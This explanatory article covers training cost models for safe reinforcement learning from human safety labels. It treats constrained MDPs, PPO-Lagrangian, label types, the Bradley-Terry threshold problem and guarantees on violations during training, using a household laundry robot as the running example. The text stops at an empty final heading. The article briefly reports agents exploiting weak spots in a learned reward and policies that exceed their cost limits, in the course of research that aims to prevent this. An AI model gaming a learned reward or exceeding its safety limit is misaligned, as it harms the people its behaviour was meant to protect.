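# Training cost models from human labels of unsafe states and trajectories

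## How human labels become a safety cost

A cost model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts how much harm an agent does at each step of its work. Engineers train it on the judgments of people who watch what the agent did and mark it safe or unsafe, or say which of two behaviors was safer. The trained model can then score behavior that nobody has reviewed, and the agent learns its task while keeping its total predicted harm under a limit. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. It suits tasks that have an easily quantified goal but dangers that are hard to express in numbers.

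A household robot might carry laundry across an upstairs landing, past the top of a staircase. It earns a higher reward the sooner the basket reaches the bedroom, and the quickest route runs along the edge of the top step. Nobody in the house could write down how close is too close for each speed and basket load, but anyone watching would recognize a near miss.

### A task with a limit on harm

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the robot's position, speed and load. An action is what the agent does next, such as turning a wheel. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A segment is any contiguous part of a trajectory.

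Each state and action carries two numbers, a reward r and a cost c. The standard way to combine them is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action):

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

$J_r$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight, and d is the safety threshold.

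The constraint applies to an expectation, so it limits the average cost over many runs. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step with a wheel over the edge, the limit d is 5, and the discount factor γ is 1. A policy that never touches the edge in nine runs and hangs over it for fifty steps in the tenth has an average cost of exactly 5, so it satisfies the constraint. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard. They mention stricter constraints, including limits on the probability of a high total cost and limits that apply in every state, but their own experiments used the average.

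Lagrangian methods solve the problem by putting a price on cost. In the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, they look for

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

where λ, the multiplier, is the price. PPO-Lagrangian, the version that recurs most in work on learned costs, alternates between two updates: proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and then λ rises if the measured cost is above d and falls, never below zero, if it is under. If the robot averages 12 costly steps against a limit of 5, and the step size for λ is 0.05, one update lifts λ from 0 to 0.35. Each step over the edge now takes 0.35 off the score.

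The Lagrange multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened, so the cost tends to swing around the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller to damp these swings, which can last until the end of training. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) gave PPO-Lagrangian the true cost and a limit of 25 in simulated driving-in-circles tasks, and on two of them the finished policies had average costs of 29.1 and 28.3. An agent with a learned cost may therefore violate the limit even if the cost was learned well.

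### Why harm gets its own number

A simpler design would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot nears the stairs. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot check in advance how safe a given penalty will make the robot. If the penalty is too small, the robot will be unsafe. If it is too large, the robot may learn nothing, and a laundry robot, for example, may never leave the laundry room.

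In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that, in deep learning generally, a penalty weight sets a rate of exchange between two goals and does not directly enforce a required level of either. In one of their examples, a network had to shed at least half of its parameters. Finding a suitable weight by repeated bisection took seven training runs, while a constrained method needs one. In another, a small non-convex problem, no weight works because every choice pushes the solution to one extreme or the other and misses the point that just meets the limit. They also note that raising a threshold visibly relaxes the rule, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for ordinary tuning. They grant that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data.

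Enforcing safety can still reduce reward even when the two are kept separate. Across the 18 constrained environments in Ray and colleagues' benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian reduced constraint violation to 2.6% of plain PPO's level, but it earned only 24% of plain PPO's reward.

Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs can be reused across tasks more easily than rewards. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use in teaching a robot any other job, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. Likewise, the staircase is just as dangerous when the robot carries laundry as when it vacuums.

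Someone still has to write the cost function, and driving shows how hard that can be. Travel time can serve as the reward, but Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that the cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and the position of every nearby car and pedestrian. Computing such a function in a detailed simulator can take too much computation to be practical. Low and colleagues give a harder case: leaving the lane at low speed to avoid a pothole or an animal may be right, while doing so at high speed on a clear road is wrong. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but a fixed cost per second could penalize the wrong driver, since a slow, careful car takes longer to get around the pothole. Adding a term for speed would help, but it wouldn't account for changes in the weather or the animal's movement.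 Both the form of the cost and how much of it to tolerate depend on the circumstances, but a person can still look at the drive and say whether it was acceptable.

Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints merely move the specification problem from one function to another. They argue that methods for learning rewards from people can also learn costs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of those methods in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari players on rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

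### Kinds of label

People can label a single state, a segment of a trajectory, a whole trajectory or a pair of trajectories. Choosing among these involves a tradeoff between the labeler's effort and the amount of information each label provides.

| Label | At the staircase | Work for the labeler | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| State label | "Unsafe" for the moment a wheel hangs over the top step | One judgment for every moment shown | How bad the moment was, if the label is only safe or unsafe |
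| Segment label | "Unsafe" for a ten-second stretch of the trip | One judgment per stretch | Which moment in the stretch earned the label |
| Whole-trajectory label | "Unsafe" for the trip from laundry room to bedroom | One judgment per run, after watching all of it | Which of perhaps hundreds of steps were at fault |
| Stop signal | A press of the stop button as the robot reaches the edge | Constant attention, then one press | What would have happened next, and whether the press came early |
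| Safety comparison | "The second trip was safer than the first" | Two behaviors to watch for one answer | Whether either trip was acceptable |

With absolute labels, a 500-step trajectory needs 500 labels if people judge each state, ten if they judge 50-step segments, and one if they judge the whole trajectory. Chirra and colleagues designed their method for longer segments to reduce this effort, and they ask for binary labels because people are less consistent when they give numbers. In their driving tasks, however, the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe, leaving the model no safe segments to compare them with, so they used labels for single steps instead.

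"Unsafe" can mean two different things when it applies to more than one moment. Chirra and colleagues tell the evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, because they argue that people would be less consistent if they counted unsafe states or relied on a general impression. Under that rule, a "safe" label means every step in the segment was safe, while an "unsafe" label means at least one step was unsafe but doesn't identify which. Low and colleagues instead treat a run as unsafe once its accumulated harm exceeds some tolerance, so a run labeled "safe" may still include harmful steps. They also use labels at checkpoints during the run. If the run was still acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the total crossed the tolerance somewhere between steps 21 and 40, though earlier steps may have contributed most of the harm. Identifying the steps responsible for a label,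 known as blame assignment, requires separate methods.

A stop signal seems to settle the matter, since a stop at the first violation would point straight at the unsafe state. People do not wait that long. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the chance of a stop in state s as

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big]\Big)$$

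The sum runs over the future, so the person is reacting to harm they expect. The larger α and γ are, the more cautious the person is and the earlier they stop the robot. (This γ describes the labeler's foresight and need not equal the CMDP's γ.) If someone stops the robot a meter from the stairs, they mark a harmless patch of carpet, and a cost model that treats the marked state as unsafe will learn to assign a high cost to carpet. Stops are also rare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as a supplement to other feedback because they carry so little information.

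In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how large a set of candidate reward functions remains consistent with each type of feedback. Emergency stops left the largest set, both with five queries and with unlimited data. Comparisons left the smallest set when data were unlimited, because they can order all trajectories against one another. That analysis concerns rewards, for which a learner mostly needs an ordering. A cost must also stay within a threshold. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of learning from comparisons, ties the probability of each choice to the difference between two hidden scores, so it does not supply that threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) therefore treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknowns to be learned.

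The evidence that comparisons are easier for people to give is more mixed than the literature sometimes implies. Christiano and colleagues found them easier than numerical scores in some domains, and their contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by contrast, 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. On one task the comparisons took more than twice as long as the ratings, mainly because the paired videos looked so alike. The two results may be compatible, since a rough rating is probably less taxing than a precise score. Both studies timed judgments of how well a simulated body moved, rather than whether something was dangerous.

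### The training loop

With a type of label chosen, training goes round a loop. For the laundry robot, one round might look like this.

1. The robot makes fifty trips across a simulated landing under its current policy, and the computer records every state, action and reward.
2. Software selects some of the trips to show. Chirra and colleagues, for instance, show a trip only if it contains enough states unlike those already labeled.
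3. A person labels the selected trips. In Chirra and colleagues' design, the evaluator sees the whole trip first and then judges it segment by segment. The answers join all the earlier ones in a store.
4. The cost model trains on the store until its predictions agree with the labels as well as they can. Steps that turn up mostly in unsafe segments end with a high predicted cost.
5. The cost model prices every step of all fifty trips, including the ones nobody watched, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier.

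The labels become worth the effort of collecting them in the fifth step. Christiano and colleagues' agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, because the learned function scored the rest.

Then the robot sets off again, and the cycle is repeated because the robot's behavior changes. Once it has learned to keep clear of the top step, it may start squeezing between the banister and a plant stand, where it has never been and no label applies. If the cost model were fitted only once, to the first fifty trips, its estimates there would be guesses. For this reason, Low and colleagues retrain their model whenever at least 20 newly selected trajectories are ready for labeling. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training stopped the agent from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward.

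Chirra and colleagues collect labels between rounds because an agent may have to act in real time and cannot wait for one. Stop signals, however, must arrive during the run. In Poletti and colleagues' method, each stop signal sends the agent back to its starting point, and a run without one counts as evidence of safety. Their policy update subtracts the estimated cost from the reward, so the constraints learned from people become a penalty with a fixed weight.

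### People and simulated labelers

In most published experiments on controlling agents, a simulated labeler carries out the third step instead of a person. This is a program that reads the true cost from the simulator and turns it into labels. The learning algorithm receives only the labels. On the landing, the programmer might define the true cost as 1 whenever a wheel overhangs the top step, and have the program mark every segment that contains a 1 as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues generated all their feedback this way. Low and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, with a hidden limit of 25.

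Labels computed from a known true cost are much easier to get than human ones. Low and colleagues' method used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labeled trajectories on each of eight tasks, with a label at every twentieth step. Buying that many labels from people would be very expensive. The true cost also lets experimenters count how often the trained agent actually breaks the rule. When the labels come from people, there may be no true cost to check against.

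Using scripted labels is somewhat circular, though. The reason for learning a cost was that nobody can write it down, but a script can only give labels where somebody has. These experiments therefore use tasks where a short formula captures the danger, and the labels follow that formula exactly every time. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways its scripted labels differ from human ones: people prefer to give less direct answers, can label only a small part of the data, and make errors.

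Researchers can program some of these failings into a scripted labeler. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, starts with a perfect judge and then adds random choices, extra weight on the end of a clip, and a fixed chance of giving the wrong answer. But these are still only the errors a programmer thought of. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared scripted and human labels directly, and existing methods did better with the scripted ones on some easy movement tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), however, one of the competing methods did markedly worse with scripted labels than with human ones. So no standard discount applies to results from scripted labels. Both comparisons measured task performance, and the gap could be larger or smaller for safety judgments.

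A study with human participants may not have trained anything on their answers. Poletti and colleagues recruited 100 volunteers to say when they would halt an agent in recorded videos, but the agent learned to avoid hazards from stops generated by the formula above. This kind of experiment supports the formula as a description of people and the algorithm as a way of learning from the formula. It doesn't show whether the agent would have learned as much from the volunteers themselves, and nearly every control result obtained with a script leaves the same question open. Most safety labels that people have given concern the text of language models, which involves no physical hazards such as a staircase.

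## Why safety comparisons do not set a threshold

A cost model trained only on comparisons can learn which laundry trips were worse and, under a strong assumption, by how much, but it cannot learn the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable trips.

### Adding a constant to every cost

For safety, the hidden score that the Bradley-Terry model gives a trajectory τ is its total predicted cost, $\hat C(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \hat c(s_t, a_t)$, where the hat marks a learned quantity. The probability that a labeler judges τ₁ safer than τ₂, written τ₁ ≻ τ₂, is

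$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two trips have equal costs, the labeler calls either one safer 50% of the time. If the first costs 3 and the second 5, the labeler calls the first safer 88% of the time. The labeler makes mistakes less often as the difference in cost grows.

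Training adjusts the cost model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. In the notation of *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, this is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}} = -\mathbb E\big[\mu_1 \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\big]$$

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the labeler called τ₁ safer, and the reverse otherwise. For the trips at 3 and 5, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler picks the cheaper one and 2.13 if not.

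Now add the same constant k to the cost of every trajectory. The difference inside σ becomes

$$\big(\hat C(\tau_2) + k\big) - \big(\hat C(\tau_1) + k\big) = \hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)$$

so every choice has the same probability as before, and the loss is identical on any set of comparisons, however large. But a trajectory now passes the limit d only if $\hat C(\tau) + k \le d$. Suppose three trips cost 5, 20 and 40, and the limit is 25. Two of them pass. With k = 10 only the first passes, and with k = −20 all three do. The comparisons fit each of these versions equally well.

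The constant can hide easily in a cost for single steps, for instance as an extra charge on the first step of every trip. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. They studied rewards, but the algebra is the same for costs. With unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories, a learner can still move cost between the steps of a trajectory and shift every total by one constant. (Transitions that the agent can never reach are free too, but they don't matter here.)

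The ambiguity disappears if people can compare fragments of any length, including an empty one. An empty fragment has a total cost of zero, so asking whether one step is safer than no step shows whether the step's cost is below or above zero. This is an odd question to ask a labeler, and the answer only shows where harm begins, so a household that accepts some near misses would still have to say how many.

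In language-model training the problem is worse, because labelers usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by setting a relative limit, which requires the new model's average safety score to exceed a reference model's by a chosen margin. Any constant attached to a prompt appears in both averages and cancels. But how safe the new model must be then depends on how safe the reference is, so a laundry robot that is a fixed margin safer than a reckless one may still be dangerous.

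Some theoretical work assumes a threshold. For example, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes fitting a cost to comparisons alone and sets the threshold at zero for simplicity. This is harmless if the true cost is already zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe, but the comparisons can't place the zero there.

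### Where the unit of cost comes from

Comparisons leave the unit of cost open as well. To see this, write the labeler's consistency into the formula as a number β:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1)]\big)$$

Doubling every cost and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Researchers usually set β to 1, which makes a cost gap of 1 the difference in harm at which people pick the safer trajectory 73% of the time. A limit of 25 steps with a wheel over the edge cannot be converted directly into that unit.

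This means that the size of a gap comes entirely from how often people choose "wrongly". Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than perfect ones. If the noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and each pair comes up often enough to measure the choice probabilities, those probabilities reveal the gaps, whereas choices from a labeler who never errs reveal only the order. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps either, and real datasets rarely repeat a pair often enough.

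Simulated labelers often make no errors, so training a Bradley-Terry model on their answers can always reduce the loss by widening the gaps between scores. The loss on a correctly ordered pair is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The final scale of the scores then depends on when training stops, or on an extra penalty that keeps them small.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024), which trains language models under a learned cost, adds such a penalty on squared scores to stabilize training. If the cost model were trained on comparisons alone, the penalty would also set the constant, because squared scores are smallest when their average is zero. But the average score in a dataset has no particular connection with safety. If nine-tenths of the trips were dangerous, a threshold at the average would put some of the dangerous ones on the safe side.

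Dai and colleagues tested a model trained only on comparisons of harmfulness. It predicted 69.5% of the comparisons in a test set but only 55.4% of the safe/unsafe labels. Moving the threshold would not have helped, because the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped too much. A different unknown constant for each prompt could explain the overlap, but a single constant for all prompts could not. The experiment does not isolate the cause.

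### An imaginary trajectory at the threshold

The usual repair is to collect absolute safety labels too, and to treat each one as a comparison with a trajectory that nobody has seen. Call it τ₀, and suppose its true cost is exactly d. Judging a trip safe then amounts to judging it safer than τ₀. Since the comparisons leave the constant free, the learner can choose it so that $\hat C(\tau_0) = 0$. The Bradley-Terry formula gives

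$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = P(\tau \succ \tau_0) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_0) - \hat C(\tau)\big) = \sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat C(\tau)}}$$

The learned cost represents β(C − d), the amount by which the true cost C exceeds the threshold d, in the labelers' units. It is negative when the true cost is below the threshold. A trip with a learned cost of −2 has an 88% chance of being labeled safe, compared with 50% at 0 and 12% at 2. Learning this cost doesn't require filming τ₀ or knowing d.

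Both kinds of label can now train one function. Write a for the trajectory that the labeler judged more harmful and b for the other, and let s be +1 for an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\mathbb E\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_a) - \hat C(\tau_b)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_a \hat C(\tau_a)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_b \hat C(\tau_b)\big)\Big]$$

The first term falls as the unsafe trip's cost rises above the safe trip's. The other two fall as the unsafe trip's cost rises above zero and the safe trip's cost drops below it. If the unsafe trip has a learned cost of 1 and the safe one has −2, the three terms contribute 0.05, 0.31 and 0.13 to the loss. Most of the loss comes from the unsafe trip's own term because its cost is closer to zero.

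Dai and colleagues use this loss for text, with an imaginary response in place of the trajectory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* applies it to trajectories and adds a "dead zone" that pushes the costs of unsafe ones further above zero.

The idea appeared earlier in *Multilabel classification via calibrated label ranking* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2008), which sorts a document's possible topics by relevance and also decides which ones apply. A ranking has no natural zero point, so the paper adds an artificial topic to mark the boundary, with every relevant topic ranked above it and every irrelevant one below. The paper also proves that comparisons with the artificial topic train the same classifiers as ordinary relevant/irrelevant labels would.

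The safety terms in the combined loss are also plain logistic regression. The imaginary trajectory adds no information, so only the labels determine the threshold. It does give a reason to put labels and comparisons on one scale, but that reason depends on people being equally consistent in both tasks. Someone might compare two videos quite reliably and still be inconsistent about what counts as unsafe. In that case, β differs between the two kinds of answer, and a single scale fits neither well.

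Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, arrived at the logistic formula without an imaginary trajectory. In their model, the probability that a whole run is labeled "good" is σ of a weighted sum of the run's features. If each step contributes separately to that sum, its negative corresponds to $\hat C$. They proved that an agent with a finite number of states and actions can learn from one such label per run. Over N runs, its total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of N, so the average shortfall shrinks toward zero. So learning does not require comparisons, though they may speed it up. In Dai and colleagues' first round of training, the model trained on both labels and comparisons predicted 74.5% of comparisons, against 69.5% for the model trained on comparisons alone.

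### When comparisons outweigh a safe label

The terms of the combined loss can conflict. Suppose two responses, y₁ and y₂, are both labeled safe, but y₂ is slightly more harmful. The comparison term pushes y₂'s cost, C₂, above y₁'s cost, C₁, while the safe-label term pushes C₂ below zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison term can outweigh the label term and push C₂ above zero.

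They hold C₁ at −0.9 and collect the terms that contain C₂, with N comparisons and K labels:

$$\mathcal L(C_2) = -N \log \sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K \log \sigma(-C_2)$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\,\big(1 + e^{\,C_2 - C_1}\big)$$

At C₂ = 0.1, just on the unsafe side, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 2. So with about two comparisons per label, the best-fitting cost for a safe response is positive. Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the ratio N/K is (K − 1)/2, and ranking more responses makes the problem worse. C₂ crosses zero when the ratio is 1.73. The ratio is 1.5 with four responses and 2 with five.

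The algebra is correct, but it rests on three assumptions.

- **C₁ cannot move.** In training it normally can, and lowering it satisfies both the comparison and y₁'s own safe label. Once C₁ has dropped far enough, C₂ can drop too. The conflict lasts only if something holds C₁ up, such as a penalty on large scores or a network that can barely distinguish the two responses.
- **Every pair sets a response like y₂ against one like y₁.** Five responses make ten pairs, but if two of the five are of one kind and three of the other, only six pairs are mixed. No other split gives more.
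- **The number of labels grows only with K.** In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair carries the labels of both its members, so y₂'s safe label enters again with each new comparison.

Whether the argument applies to Safe RLHF depends on the third assumption. With one copy of the label per comparison, the ratio is 1 however many responses people rank. The equation then reduces to C₂ = C₁/2, which is −0.45 when C₁ = −0.9, so y₂ stays safe. The same holds for any negative C₁, because at C₂ = 0 the label pushes the cost down with a force of ½, while the comparison pushes it up with a force of σ(C₁), which is less than ½.

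Comparisons could outweigh the safety labels in a dataset where each laundry trip gets a single label, counted once, but appears in many comparisons. A safe trip that lost to four even safer ones, all with costs fixed at −0.9, would end up with a cost of about 0.7, and the model would give it only a one-in-three chance of being safe. Giving the label terms more weight would prevent this.

Pandit and colleagues' solution is to drop the comparisons and train a classifier on safe/unsafe labels alone. They show safe responses that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe, including one that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. But they attribute those errors to sensitivity to words such as "lock picking", so the examples are not evidence that comparisons outweighed the labels. Dropping comparisons also has a drawback. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's scores as the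 cost, training made the language model harmless much less efficiently than training with their combined model did.

### The same order and labels, but a different mean

Suppose the combined loss works perfectly, so the cost model ranks every trajectory correctly and puts each on the correct side of the threshold. The mean cost, which the CMDP limits, can still be wrong.

A policy with a mean cost threshold of 25 makes ten trips. Nine cost 10 each and the tenth costs 200, so the mean is 29 and the policy breaks the limit. If the model predicts 30 for the tenth trip instead of 200, that trip is still the worst and still unsafe, so no label or ranking changes, but the predicted mean falls to 12. An agent trained on this model would appear to have plenty of room to take more risks. If costs can't be negative, the order and labels of these ten trips are compatible with any mean above 2.5.

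*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that errors in practice will tend to be in this dangerous direction. One accident often leads to others, as when a robot that has hit an obstacle remains stuck among hazards, so a few trajectories have very high costs. The Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution of costs, which cuts off this long tail and makes the estimated mean too low.

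In principle, noisy choices could reveal how far away the tenth trip is, because the Bradley-Terry model relates how often labelers choose each trip to the gap in cost. Suppose labelers are consistent enough to pick the safer trip 73% of the time when the true costs differ by 10. They would then misjudge a trip at 10 against a trip at 30 about 12% of the time, which is easy to measure. But they would misjudge a trip at 10 against a trip at 200 only once in roughly 180 million comparisons, and in practice nobody could distinguish that gap from a gap of 100. Adding trips at 30, 50, 70 and so on would let the smaller gaps be measured and summed, but that requires many repeated judgments of trips that are all plainly unsafe.

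Another mismatch is that the imaginary trajectory sets zero as the boundary for a single trajectory, while the constraint requires an average below zero. If half of a policy's trips have a learned cost of −3 and half have +3, the average is zero but half the trips are unsafe. Dai and colleagues first state their constraint for every response, then relax it to an average because the strict form is hard to enforce. They add an adjustable offset that makes the average limit stricter, to influence how often harmful responses occur.

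### Limiting how often trajectories are unacceptable

If the labels say only whether a trajectory was acceptable, the constraint can ask for that directly. Low and colleagues require a minimum share p of acceptable trajectories:

$$P_{\tau \sim \pi}(\tau \text{ is acceptable}) \ge p$$

The experiments use p = 0.9. The labelers set the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and p is how often the policy must stay on the acceptable side, so the gaps between costs no longer matter. This requirement means the same thing in every task, while a limit on total cost depends on the length of the run and on how the designer counts harm.

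Neither kind of limit implies the other, as three policies for the laundry robot show:

| Costs of ten trips | Mean cost | Mean at most 25? | Acceptable trips | At least 90% acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 10, one at 200 | 29 | No | 90% | Yes |
| Nine at 10, one at 30 | 12 | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| Eight at 0, two at 26 | 5.2 | Yes | 80% | No |

The first two rows show that the probability limit doesn't account for severity. A trip that scrapes the banister and one that sends the robot down the stairs count equally if both are unacceptable. The third policy fails because of two trips that were barely unacceptable.

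The limit can even remove the robot's reason for caution partway through a trip. Once the trip has become unacceptable, nothing the robot does afterwards can make the violation worse, so it can hurry without further penalty. Under a limit on mean cost, each further step over the edge still adds to the total.

However, a share is easier to estimate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many trajectories, so experimenters can only approximate it. With 100 trips, the estimated mean for the policy in the first row would typically be off by about 6, which is more than the 4 by which the policy exceeds its limit. The estimated share of acceptable trips would be off by about three percentage points.

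Limits on the mean remain popular partly because they are convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an expected total cost has the same structure as an expected total reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both. The chance of keeping the total cost under a limit, however, is not a sum over steps. Whether the next risk is worth taking depends on how much harm the run has already accumulated, so the agent may have to keep track of that harm. Chatterji and colleagues also found that the best policy for earning good labels may depend on the whole history of the run, even when each step contributes separately to the score.

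A limit on expected cost can be used to limit the probability of entering any unsafe state. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for this stricter aim, in which the whole trajectory must stay within a safe set with high probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a suitable cost for a run of T + 1 states. Each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, the δ/(T + 1) terms sum to δ, so the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe states to at most δ. The probability of entering any unsafe state can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ.

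The guarantee works in one direction only, and it can be very conservative. A robot that hangs over the edge in one trip out of twenty, for fifty steps each time, has a 5% chance of an unsafe trip. But it averages 2.5 unsafe steps per trip, so it fails this test even with δ at 10%. The construction also requires knowing which individual states are unsafe, and a label on a whole trajectory doesn't identify them.

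Asking people for grades instead of a yes or no could recover some of the lost information about severity. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces Chatterji and colleagues' binary label with a score on a short scale for the whole run, and has the agent maximize the expected score. A grade for "catastrophic" would distinguish the trip at 200 from the trip at 30. Someone would still have to decide how many minor accidents, such as scraping a banister, are as bad as one serious accident, such as a fall down the stairs.

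## Proofs about safety violations while labels are being collected

In the training loop, the laundry robot makes its trips first and people label them afterwards. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real landing the robot might have to fall down the stairs before anyone could label the fall unsafe. Several groups have proved that an agent can limit or even avoid violations while learning. Each proof relies on something the agent has from the start, such as a policy that is already safe.

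### Learning about danger without trying it

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, show what happens with no such help. Suppose the robot has ten routes across the landing and doesn't know which are dangerous. Safe routes never cause damage, while unsafe route a causes damage with probability μₐ on each trip. The robot drops a route the first time it causes damage. An unsafe route survives 1/μₐ trips on average, so

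$$\mathbb E[\text{trips on unsafe routes}] \le \sum_{a \text{ unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

If three routes are unsafe and each causes damage one time in ten, the robot makes at most 30 trips on unsafe routes on average and has three accidents, however long it works. But the accidents are unavoidable, and rare dangers take longest to find. If a route causes damage once in a thousand trips, the robot will use it a thousand times on average before dropping it.

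Three scraped banisters may be tolerable, but some harm is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that pure trial and error is then hopeless, because any untried action could be the disastrous one. A falling failure rate isn't enough either, because the total risk has to shrink as well as the average. A robot that avoids catastrophe on 99.9% of trips has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand trips without one.

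Their agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. But in the worst case, an algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would and advice carries over between similar situations. The agent also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples. Then the gap between its performance and the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

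The agent needs information about actions it hasn't tried, and assumptions that justify generalizing from that information. People can provide the information by labeling actions the agent never took, or even synthetic behavior, so nobody has to stage an accident.

### Four meanings of "safe during training"

The proofs also guarantee different things, all of which their authors describe as safety.

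| Guarantee | What it requires | What the robot may still do |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe action | Every action on every training trip is safe | Nothing unsafe |
| Safe trips with high probability | Each trip has at least a 1 − δ chance of containing no unsafe action | Take an unsafe action on a fraction δ of trips |
| Every policy within the limit | Every policy the robot runs has an expected cost of at most d | Fall on some trips, if the policy's average cost stays low enough |
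| Small average violation | The expected cost, averaged over all the policies run in training, is at most slightly above d | Run a reckless policy all morning and a timid one all afternoon |

The last guarantee allows error cancellation, meaning that policies below the cost limit can offset policies above it. With a limit of 25, four successive policies with expected costs of 45, 5, 45 and 5 average exactly 25, so the average violation is zero. Counting only the excesses gives a total violation of 40. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) defines both measures and notes that a bound on the second implies a bound on the first, but not the reverse.

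All known bounds for primal-dual methods, the family that includes the Lagrangian method, allowed cancellation until *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proved one that doesn't. The total excess of the paper's algorithm grows more slowly than the number of training rounds, but there can still be many violations. If the total grew like the square root of the number of rounds, for example, it would rise from 10 after 100 rounds to 100 after 10,000, while the average excess per round fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

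### SABRE and the region of disagreement

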